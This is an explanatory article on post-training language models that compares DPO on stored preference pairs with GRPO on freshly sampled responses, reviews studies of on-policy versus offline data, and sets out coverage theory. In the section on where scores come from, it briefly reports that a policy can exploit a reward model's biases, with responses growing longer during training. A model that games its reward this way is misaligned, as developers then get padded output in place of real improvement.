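# Training Language Models on Offline Preference Pairs and Fresh Responses in One Loss

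## What are offline preference pairs and on-policy responses?

A language model is a program that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, so that its answers are more often correct or people like them more. Much of post-training works by comparing answers, making the model more likely to produce those a judge rated well and less likely to produce those the judge rated badly.

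Those answers can come from a dataset assembled beforehand, usually as offline preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a response the judge chose and a response the judge rejected. The model can also write new responses during training, which are then scored. Researchers often call these responses on-policy, though they disagree about how new a response must be to count as on-policy.

A small example illustrates the formulas. The prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", and the model can give only three responses. Response A shows the working, 340 + 68, and the answer 408. Response B contains an addition error and gives 398. Response C is just the number 408.

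### The policy, the reference model and the objective

In the language of reinforcement learning, the model under training is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, spell out the correspondence: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the whole response is the trajectory. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

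$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Suppose the model starts out by giving A with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.3. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of this starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

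Here $r$ is the reward, a number for how good a response is, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on text close to the kind it was fitted on, and without the penalty a policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

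Let A have reward 2, C reward 1 and B reward 0, with $\beta=1$. A policy identical to the reference model earns an average reward of 0.70 and pays nothing. A policy that always answers A earns 2 but pays 1.61, which leaves only 0.39. The best policy lies between them, and it has an exact formula:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In the example, the optimal policy gives A with probability 0.53, B with 0.18 and C with 0.29, and scores 1.03. Halving $\beta$ raises A's probability to 0.80. Since the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a response that the reference model almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is large compared with $\beta$. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. It is easy to compute for three responses, but a real model has too many possible responses for an exact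 sum, so developers need another way to reach the optimum.

### A loss for pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into rewards. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

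With the rewards above, a judge would prefer A to B 88% of the time and A to C 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older procedure, developers use this formula to fit a separate reward model to human comparisons. They then train the policy on freshly sampled responses scored by that reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut. Solving the formula for the best policy for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, direct preference optimisation or DPO:

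$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad s_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The term $s_\theta(y)$ is positive when the policy gives a response more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin. It measures how far the policy has moved towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

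A gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are multiplied by a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so pairs that the policy still orders wrongly count for more. For the pair in which A is chosen and B rejected, the margin is 0 and the weight 0.5 before the first update. At the example's optimal policy, the margin is 2, the difference between the two rewards, and the weight is 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

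How far the loss pushes the margin depends on the labels. If judges prefer B in 12 of every 100 comparisons, the opposing gradients balance at a margin of about 2. If there is only a single label, preferring A, they never balance, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the logistic shape of the loss. Other methods use squared or hinge losses on the same margin, which limit its growth.

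The formula has no term for the probability that the source of A and B would produce them, so the loss can take pairs from any source. C does not appear in the formula either, so training on this pair changes the probability of C only as a side effect.

### A loss for groups of fresh responses

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, starts from responses that the policy has just written. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO instead compares each response with others to the same prompt. For every prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, a scorer gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each response receives an advantage:

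$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the multiplication prompt, A, B, B and C, and only A and C are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and C each have an advantage of +1 and each B has −1. If only one of the four were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would each have −0.58. Correct answers are therefore reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from those responses.

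The loss applies the advantage of a response to each of its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big\}\right],$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})},\qquad D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1.$$

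The model $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the group. Developers may make several updates on one group, and by the second update the policy has already changed. The importance ratio $\rho$ measures that change for each token, and clipping limits how much of it the loss rewards. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the loss stops improving once the probability of a token in A has risen by 20% or the probability of a token in B has fallen by 20%. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, clipping doesn't reduce the correction. DeepSeek's researchers made a single update after each round of sampling, so the ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

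The term $D$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at each token. In its formula, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ stand for the probabilities that the two models assign to that token. $D$ is zero where these probabilities are equal and positive elsewhere. *DeepSeekMath* reports a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04 and groups of 64 responses.

Papers often change this formula. A common variant called DAPO, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes it, averages over all the tokens in a group instead of response by response, and uses separate lower and upper clipping bounds. The *Reasoning Curriculum* version also omits the KL penalty. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides by neither response length nor the standard deviation. The meaning of "reference model" also varies. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and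 Ethayarajh, 2025) uses the term for $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and calls the frozen starting model the baseline.

### Where the scores come from

An offline pair is already labelled with the preferred response. A fresh response has no label, so something must score it within seconds, and this happens thousands of times during training. One option is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Developers fit it to past comparisons by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which again uses the Bradley-Terry formula. The other option is a verifier, a program that checks the final answer against a known correct answer.

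Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model called Athene-RM-8B to score responses to open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For mathematics problems they used Math-Verify, a verifier that accepts different written forms of the same number, such as 1/2 for 0.5. The choice of scorer changes what the policy learns. A verifier gives A and C the same reward because both end in 408. A reward model that favors worked steps might score the group A, B, B, C as 2, 0, 0 and 1, and C's advantage would drop from +1 to +0.30. Verifiers need a reference answer, which most requests lack. Reward models can score responses to almost any request, but they have biases that a policy can exploit. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses grow longer during training on WildChat and thought this happened because the reward model favored longer responses.

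The two options can overlap. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, trained their reward model on data that a correctness rule had labelled. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes another arrangement called online AI feedback. The current model writes two responses, a second language model picks the better one, and the current model is trained on the resulting pair with the DPO loss. Human judges would cost too much at that pace.

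As this arrangement shows, preference pairs can consist of fresh responses. Lanchantin and colleagues also build pairs this way. When they have a reward model, they pair the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and when they have a verifier, they pair a random correct response with a random incorrect one. DPO is associated with offline data because using it that way is customary and convenient. The choice between pairs and groups of responses is separate from the choice of when they were generated.

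### Who wrote the response, and when

In reinforcement learning, the target policy is the one being trained and the behaviour policy is the one that produces the data, as defined in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Learning is on-policy if the two are the same and off-policy if they differ. For language models, the data come from four kinds of generator.

- Other models or people may have written the responses before training began. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has about 60,000 prompts, and its responses come from a pool of models that ranges from GPT-4 down to small open ones.
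- The initial model may have written them, in one round of sampling just before training.
- A recent checkpoint, meaning a copy of the policy from some updates ago, may have written them during training.
- The current model may have written them for the very update in which they serve.

Response A could have the same wording in all four cases. The cases differ in how likely the policy is to write such responses now, and so in how closely a dataset of them resembles the policy's own behaviour, including its mistakes. A stored response can also change class. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as on-policy in the round that produced it and as off-policy in every later round that reuses it. By the same logic, an initial-model response is a current-model response only at the first update.

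The literature does not label these four classes consistently, mostly because papers disagree on what to call responses from the initial model. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, sample responses from the initial model, train on them with DPO and call the data on-policy, though they concede in a footnote that traditional reinforcement learning would call it off-policy. Lanchantin and colleagues also train with DPO on responses that the initial model generated once, but call this offline, and *DeepSeekMath* uses the term the same way. Li and Khashabi thus treat initial-model responses as the model's own data and compare them with text by other models, while Lanchantin and colleagues treat them as stale data and compare them with text by the current model. Readers may therefore mistake "on-policy beats off-policy" and "online beats offline" for the same finding.

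Li and Khashabi cite DPO as a notable example of off-policy training, but the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline begins by sampling both responses from the reference model, which is normally the initial model. They expected practitioners to prefer public datasets. If the model that generated the pairs was unavailable, they recommended first training the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, to bring it closer to the data.

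Other papers separate two distinctions that the labels "offline" and "on-policy" combine. *BPO* (2024) defines online learning as training on data from intermediate versions of the model, and on-policy learning as the special case in which the data always come from the current version. Zhao and colleagues also use "on-policy" only for responses from the current model, and they use "offline" and "online" to describe whether the dataset is fixed.

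| Who wrote the response, and when | Li and Khashabi | Lanchantin and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | *BPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models or people, before training | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | offline |
| The initial model, before training | on-policy | offline | off-policy | offline |
| A recent checkpoint, during training | no separate label | semi-online | off-policy | online but not on-policy |
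| The current model | on-policy | online | on-policy | online and on-policy |

The usage of "on-policy" varies in other papers too. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, counts GRPO as on-policy even when several updates reuse one batch, because the ratio corrects for the policy's small drift over those updates. In robotics, *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026) uses "on-policy" for whatever data the initial policy collected, as Li and Khashabi do, and reserves "online" for data that continue to arrive. *CroCo* (2026), on preference training across languages, shows that the label depends on which model is being trained: responses written by aya-3B are on-policy when training aya-3B and off-policy when training EuroLLM-9B. To compare two studies safely, one needs to know which model wrote the responses in each and when.

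### What each source costs

Offline pairs take little work to use because the responses have already been written and judged, and any number of later projects can train on the same file. The reference model's probabilities for a stored response never change, so a project can compute them once and save them, as Cheng and colleagues do. Training then resembles ordinary supervised learning, with no text generation, and the judges can be human because each pair is judged only once. Responses from the initial model require one round of generation and scoring, after which they can also be stored and reused.

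Training on responses from the current model takes a lot of computation because new ones must be generated at every step. *DeepSeekMath* reports sampling 64 responses for each question, with about 144,000 questions in the pool. Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 high-end graphics processors to generate text and another 32 for training. In their main runs on a small model, Cheng and colleagues generated 40 responses for each of 16,254 prompts, or 650,160 in total, in addition to three stored responses per prompt. Liu and colleagues say that constant sampling and labelling also makes training slow and often unstable. Intermediate methods such as semi-online training, which refreshes the generator only every few updates, save some of this time.

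A developer who has good preference pairs and can also sample fresh responses would like to use both, but the losses for them don't fit together directly. DPO takes two responses and a label for which is better, without numerical rewards. GRPO takes a group of responses with numerical rewards, and its ratio divides by the probabilities that the generating model gave to the tokens. If a GPT-4 answer from an old dataset is added to a GRPO group, its reward shifts the average that every other response is compared with, and the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its tokens are usually unknown. Adding the two losses together avoids this but requires choosing their relative weight. Researchers have still found ways to combine the two kinds of data. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025), for instance, uses offline pairs and fresh verified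 responses in one scheme with a GRPO loss. The problem is how a single update can learn from both kinds of response, and how much each response should count.

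## Does fresh data beat fixed data?

Combining offline pairs with fresh responses is worthwhile only if neither source is always better. In experiments that test the sources separately, training on a model's current responses nearly always works better than training on responses it wrote before training began. Whether the model's own responses work better than other models' text depends on the starting model.

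### Changing how often the generator is refreshed

Lanchantin and colleagues compared current with old responses by varying only how often they updated the model that writes them. All their main runs start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. One copy receives the training updates, and another, the generator, writes the responses. After every $s$ updates, the researchers copied the new weights into the generator. At $s=1$, every response comes from the current model, and training is online. At $s=\infty$, the generator never changes, so the pairs for offline DPO all come from the initial model. The settings in between are semi-online.

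For mathematics, they trained on problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and tested on Math500 and held-out NuminaMath problems, averaging over 50 attempts per problem. For open-ended requests, they trained on 1,000 WildChat prompts and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a system's answers with GPT-4's answers to the same 805 requests. The score is the percentage of comparisons the system wins, adjusted for answer length.

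| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
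| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

On Math500, offline DPO gained 6.3 points and online DPO gained 11.3. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO gained just under half as much as online DPO with one judge and about a quarter as much with the other.

In these experiments, the age of the responses mattered more than the form of the loss. The methods that refresh their responses are hard to tell apart. Their Math500 scores span 1.7 points, and each score has a standard error of more than a point. GRPO trailed online DPO on AlpacaEval but led by 54.3 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, when GPT-4o was the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues also added a GRPO loss to a DPO loss averaged over every correct–incorrect pair in a group, using fresh responses for both, and found no substantial difference in reward.

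The near-tie between $s=10$ and $s=1$ matters because online training leaves hardware idle. At $s=1$ the generator cannot start on a batch until the previous update ends, and the trainer must then wait for the generator. At $s=10$ the generator can write the responses for ten batches in parallel, which reduces idle time but not the number of responses. The saving grows with $s$ and is most useful for large models, which generate text slowly. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) adopts semi-online DPO for the same reason in protein design, where several predictors must evaluate each candidate. *OffSeeker* (2026) avoids online sampling altogether and trains a research agent with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of the agent's own initial attempts.

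Lanchantin and colleagues could not raise $s$ freely, because chat training was too unstable at $s=100$ and 32 updates were enough for a full pass through the 1,000 prompts. Over 1,500 updates, the offline run would go through the same pairs about 47 times, whereas at $s=5$ or $s=10$ every pass brought new responses. Part of the 30-point gap in chat may therefore come from repetition. Repetition should matter less in mathematics, where more than 250,000 training problems were available, and the gap there is smaller.

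Training on fresh responses can also improve what the scorer rewards at the expense of other skills. Online DPO on WildChat alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of prompt together avoided this drop, and the resulting model scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4o).

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model family, makes a more recent comparison, starting from another 8-billion-parameter model. Offline DPO barely changed the score on IFEval, a test of whether answers obey checkable instructions, moving it from 80.2 to 80.0, while online DPO raised it to 86.1. On Multi-IF, which spreads such instructions over several turns, offline DPO raised the score from 74.0 to 77.2 and online DPO raised it to 81.4. The online run used eight fresh responses per prompt and a judge model that did not formally check the instructions.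 The run still matched a separate reinforcement-learning run that used such checks and scored 85.8 on IFEval.

The size of the gap varies. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an offline method that narrows it, though DPO with periodically renewed pairs may still do better on some tasks. Fresh sampling also needs enough scored samples to outperform fixed data. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), which tested protein structure models, online and offline DPO performed about equally with 100 scored samples, but online DPO was clearly ahead with 500.

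### Why would fresh responses help?

In a game or a robot task, fresh experience adds information that an old dataset lacks. But in preference training, the reward model that scores fresh responses is often trained on the same offline pairs, in which case sampling adds no new human judgements. In 2024 two groups tried to explain why sampling still helps.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models, mostly with 770 million parameters, using a squared loss on the DPO margin. In place of human judges, a model with 11 billion parameters labelled the fixed pairs and later judged the trained policies. For the online runs, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to the same labelled pairs. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that no method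 gained an advantage merely by moving further from it. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

- **Coverage.** Online training might win because it sees a wider range of responses. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the file and trained a new policy on it. The text and labels were identical, but on most of the datasets the result was little better than with the original pairs. The exception was a dataset of chatbot conversations, where the shuffled file came much closer to online training. Mild shuffling did no harm, which fits the later success of semi-online training.
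- **Quality.** The offline responses might be too poor. But pairs written by the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, left the offline policy only slightly better than its starting point.
- **Classification.** A policy trained offline might be bad at recognising the better response. Preference models of the same size were indeed more accurate, but accuracy did not predict how well a policy wrote. Offline policies ordered 60–70% of the fixed pairs correctly. Online policies managed less than 50% and wrote better responses.
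- **The loss.** Pushing down rejected responses might cause the trouble. When the researchers only imitated the better response in each pair, the gap remained except on the chatbot data. With this loss, however, the shuffled file worked about as well as online training, so coverage may explain more of the gap there.
- **Size.** Policies of up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly without closing it.

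The explanation that held up was closeness to the starting policy. Offline training worked better when the starting policy had written at least one response in each pair than when later checkpoints had written both. The original pairs were also hard to beat, and Tang and colleagues had trained the starting policy to imitate all the responses in them. A later theoretical paper, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), proves that repeated sampling has an advantage under certain conditions.

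Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when fresh data helps. They varied how many responses the policy wrote before training on them, with more responses making the data staler. In one task the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model seldom wrote, and fresher data led to faster progress and a higher reward. In another task the reward favoured answers of average length, which the model already wrote, and freshness made little difference. Fresher data again did better with a model of 1.4 billion parameters and a more realistic reward.

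Tajwar and colleagues also considered whether the benefit of fresh data comes instead from pushing down bad responses, which reinforcement learning also does. They found that each helped separately. Offline DPO beat imitation of the chosen responses, and DPO on fresh pairs beat offline DPO. DPO on fresh pairs also beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the tasks where good answers were rare at the start.

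### When text by other models works better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that some models learn more from other models' text than from their own. They started with three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training, while Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-2 had only learned to imitate example conversations. The fixed pairs came from UltraFeedback and were written by other models. For the fresh pairs, each model wrote two responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a judge with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both sets of pairs.

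Each model went through two rounds of DPO, with the two data sources in all four possible sequences. Sun and colleagues call the model's own pairs on-policy, but the model generated them only at the start of a round, about 480 updates before the next refresh at the reported batch size. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores.

| Source of the pairs, by round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
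|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| The model itself | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models, then other models | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models, then itself | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Itself, then other models | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Itself, then itself | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback. Zephyr scored 33.3 when it trained on other models' text first and its own second, but only 22.2 in the reverse order. Llama did best with its own responses in both rounds. Phi-2 always did better with UltraFeedback, but its scores differ by only a point or two. With 805 test prompts, the random error for a score near 5 can be about 0.8 points, so the Phi-2 results are weak evidence.

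Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has not yet learned the judge's preferences, and training requires diverse pairs, meaning pairs whose two responses have very different probabilities under the model. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, training requires high-quality responses.

To separate the effects of these properties from that of authorship, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The responses were better than UltraFeedback's chosen ones, and the pairs, like Zephyr's own, had little contrast. At the start, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about as much as its own responses did. After a round of UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Without the length correction, the Llama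 pairs and Zephyr's own pairs gave almost the same final win rate, about 37%. At that stage, text from a good outside model gave much of the benefit of the model's own text.

The paper also gives a test for choosing a source. The model answers 2,000 prompts, and the judge compares its responses with those in the dataset. If the model's own responses win more than half the time, the paper recommends training on them. Before training, Llama's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The test identified the better source in eight of nine cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its responses then won 58% of comparisons, but UltraFeedback still gave the larger gain. Two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, never won more than half of their comparisons and did better with UltraFeedback, though their scores were very low.

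Sun and colleagues point out that the same model can be in either stage, depending on the judge and on the dataset it is compared with.

### The quality of the chosen response

The quality of the responses may matter more than whether the policy or an outside model wrote them. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of response quality on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained only on example answers. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a large reward model. With UltraFeedback prompts and the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected one moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. When they held the chosen responses fixed and widened the quality gap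 within each pair, the score rose by at most 1.4 points.

They also tried a half-fresh arrangement, with the best stored responses as chosen and responses from the current model as rejected. It scored 37.6, against 35.8 for imitating the chosen responses alone. When $\beta$ is small, this arrangement amounts to imitation of the chosen response plus a mild pull towards the reference model. The weight on every pair stays near 0.5, and pushing down responses that the policy draws according to its own probabilities has no effect on average. In the multiplication example, the policy gives response A with probability 0.2. If training pushes down whichever response the policy draws, A's raw score falls by four units in one draw out of five and rises by one unit in each of the other four, so the changes cancel.

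Fresh responses therefore add much information only if something ranks them, as the scorer does in online DPO. Using them only as the rejected responses in stored pairs adds little.

Including ranked responses from the model itself can still improve a good dataset. When they made up 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the dataset's chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor. Raising the share to 20% did not improve the score further.

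By contrast, *CroCo* attributes a difference in gains to who wrote the responses, not how good they were. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from pairs written by aya-3B, much less than from its own pairs. But changing the writer also changes the responses, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of quality.

### Do the studies disagree?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different things.

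| Study | Starting model | Older or outside responses | Fresher responses | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Initial model | Current model, or a copy up to 100 updates old | Fresher |
| Tang and colleagues | Small T5 models that had imitated the fixed responses | Public preference datasets | Current model | Fresher |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Small models, at various distances from good answers | Older copies of the policy | Current model | Fresher, if good answers are rare at the start |
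| Sun and colleagues | Llama, Zephyr, Phi-2 and two others | Other models | The model itself, once per round | Depends on the starting model |

The "on-policy" responses in the first round of Sun and colleagues' experiment come from the initial model, as do Lanchantin and colleagues' "offline" responses. The two results for Llama models are therefore consistent. Sun and colleagues found that the model's initial responses worked better than other models' text, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that its current responses worked better than its initial ones. Lanchantin and colleagues did not train on other models' text or start from a weaker model, so their findings don't contradict the Zephyr result. Li and Khashabi found that the type of task also matters, with the model's own responses working better for mathematics and coding and other models' text working better for open-ended requests.

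Differences in experimental setup may explain why the findings on quality also seem to conflict. Tang and colleagues found that better responses did not help their offline policies, while Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response mattered most. In Tang and colleagues' high-quality dataset, the same policy, 4,000 updates away from the starting model, wrote both responses in each pair. The two responses were therefore probably similar in quality and unlike what the starting model would write. Pan and colleagues changed the chosen response while keeping a clearly worse one beside it, and they started from a larger model.

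The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter judge labelled data for a 3-billion-parameter model, and training on the fixed pairs worked better than training on fresh ones. The judge had been trained on text like the fixed pairs, and the fresh responses fell outside that distribution. Tang and colleagues also found that their preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. PairRM is similarly small, so some of the poor results with Zephyr's and Phi-2's own responses may be due to the judge.

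Tajwar and colleagues found fresh sampling most useful when the starting model rarely writes good answers, but Sun and colleagues found other models' text more useful in that case. The difference in tasks may explain this disagreement. A model can learn to write shorter answers step by step, because some responses in every batch are shorter and earn a higher reward, but a weak chat model may never write an answer good enough to learn much from. Sun and colleagues also refreshed responses only once per round, so their models had little chance to improve gradually. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would start from Zephyr, refresh its responses every few updates and compare the result with training on UltraFeedback, using the same strong judge for both.

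## Why might neither source be enough alone?

Theoretical work offers reasons why fresh responses usually helped in these experiments, and why text by other models sometimes helped more. Its central concept is coverage, the extent to which a dataset includes the responses a trained policy might produce. Stored pairs give reliable information only about responses similar to those in the dataset. Sampling shows what the policy writes now, but it may miss good responses that the policy rarely gives.

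### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by comparing a response's probability under a policy with its probability under the model that wrote the data. In their main results that model is the reference model, so the stored pairs are initial-model responses. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

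$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

In the multiplication example, the reference model gives response A with probability 0.2. A policy that always answers A has a ratio of 5, and no policy has a larger one, so $C_{\text{glo}}=5$. For a real language model, the constant is enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of about $10^{-470}$ or less.

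A weaker condition, coverage within a KL ball, applies only to policies near the reference model:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\varepsilon}\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ with }\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\varepsilon.$$

$C_\varepsilon$ never exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$ and may be far smaller. But it can still be large, because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. If a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference model writes once in 200,000 attempts, the ratio is 20,000, but the divergence can be as low as 0.9. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small.

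### A counterexample with three responses

Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail without global coverage, even when it has learned the rewards of the stored responses almost perfectly. Their example has three possible responses, and the reference model never gives the third. The numbers below illustrate this failure with $\beta=1$.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
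| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Optimal policy | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A policy that DPO may return | 0.633 | 0.271 | 0.095 |

For the optimal policy, the log-ratios to the reference model are 0.336 for response 1 and −0.511 for response 2. If DPO underestimates both by 0.1, each optimal probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, which gives 0.633 and 0.271. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the remaining 0.095 goes to response 3. The reference model gives that response probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity.

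This error does not change the loss on the stored pairs, because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, which is 0.847 for both the optimal policy and the faulty one. A policy with probabilities 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90 would have the same loss. Song and colleagues assume that each log-ratio is nearly right, which rules out errors that large, but DPO still fails. They prove a similar result for a squared loss and expect other losses on stored pairs to have the same weakness.

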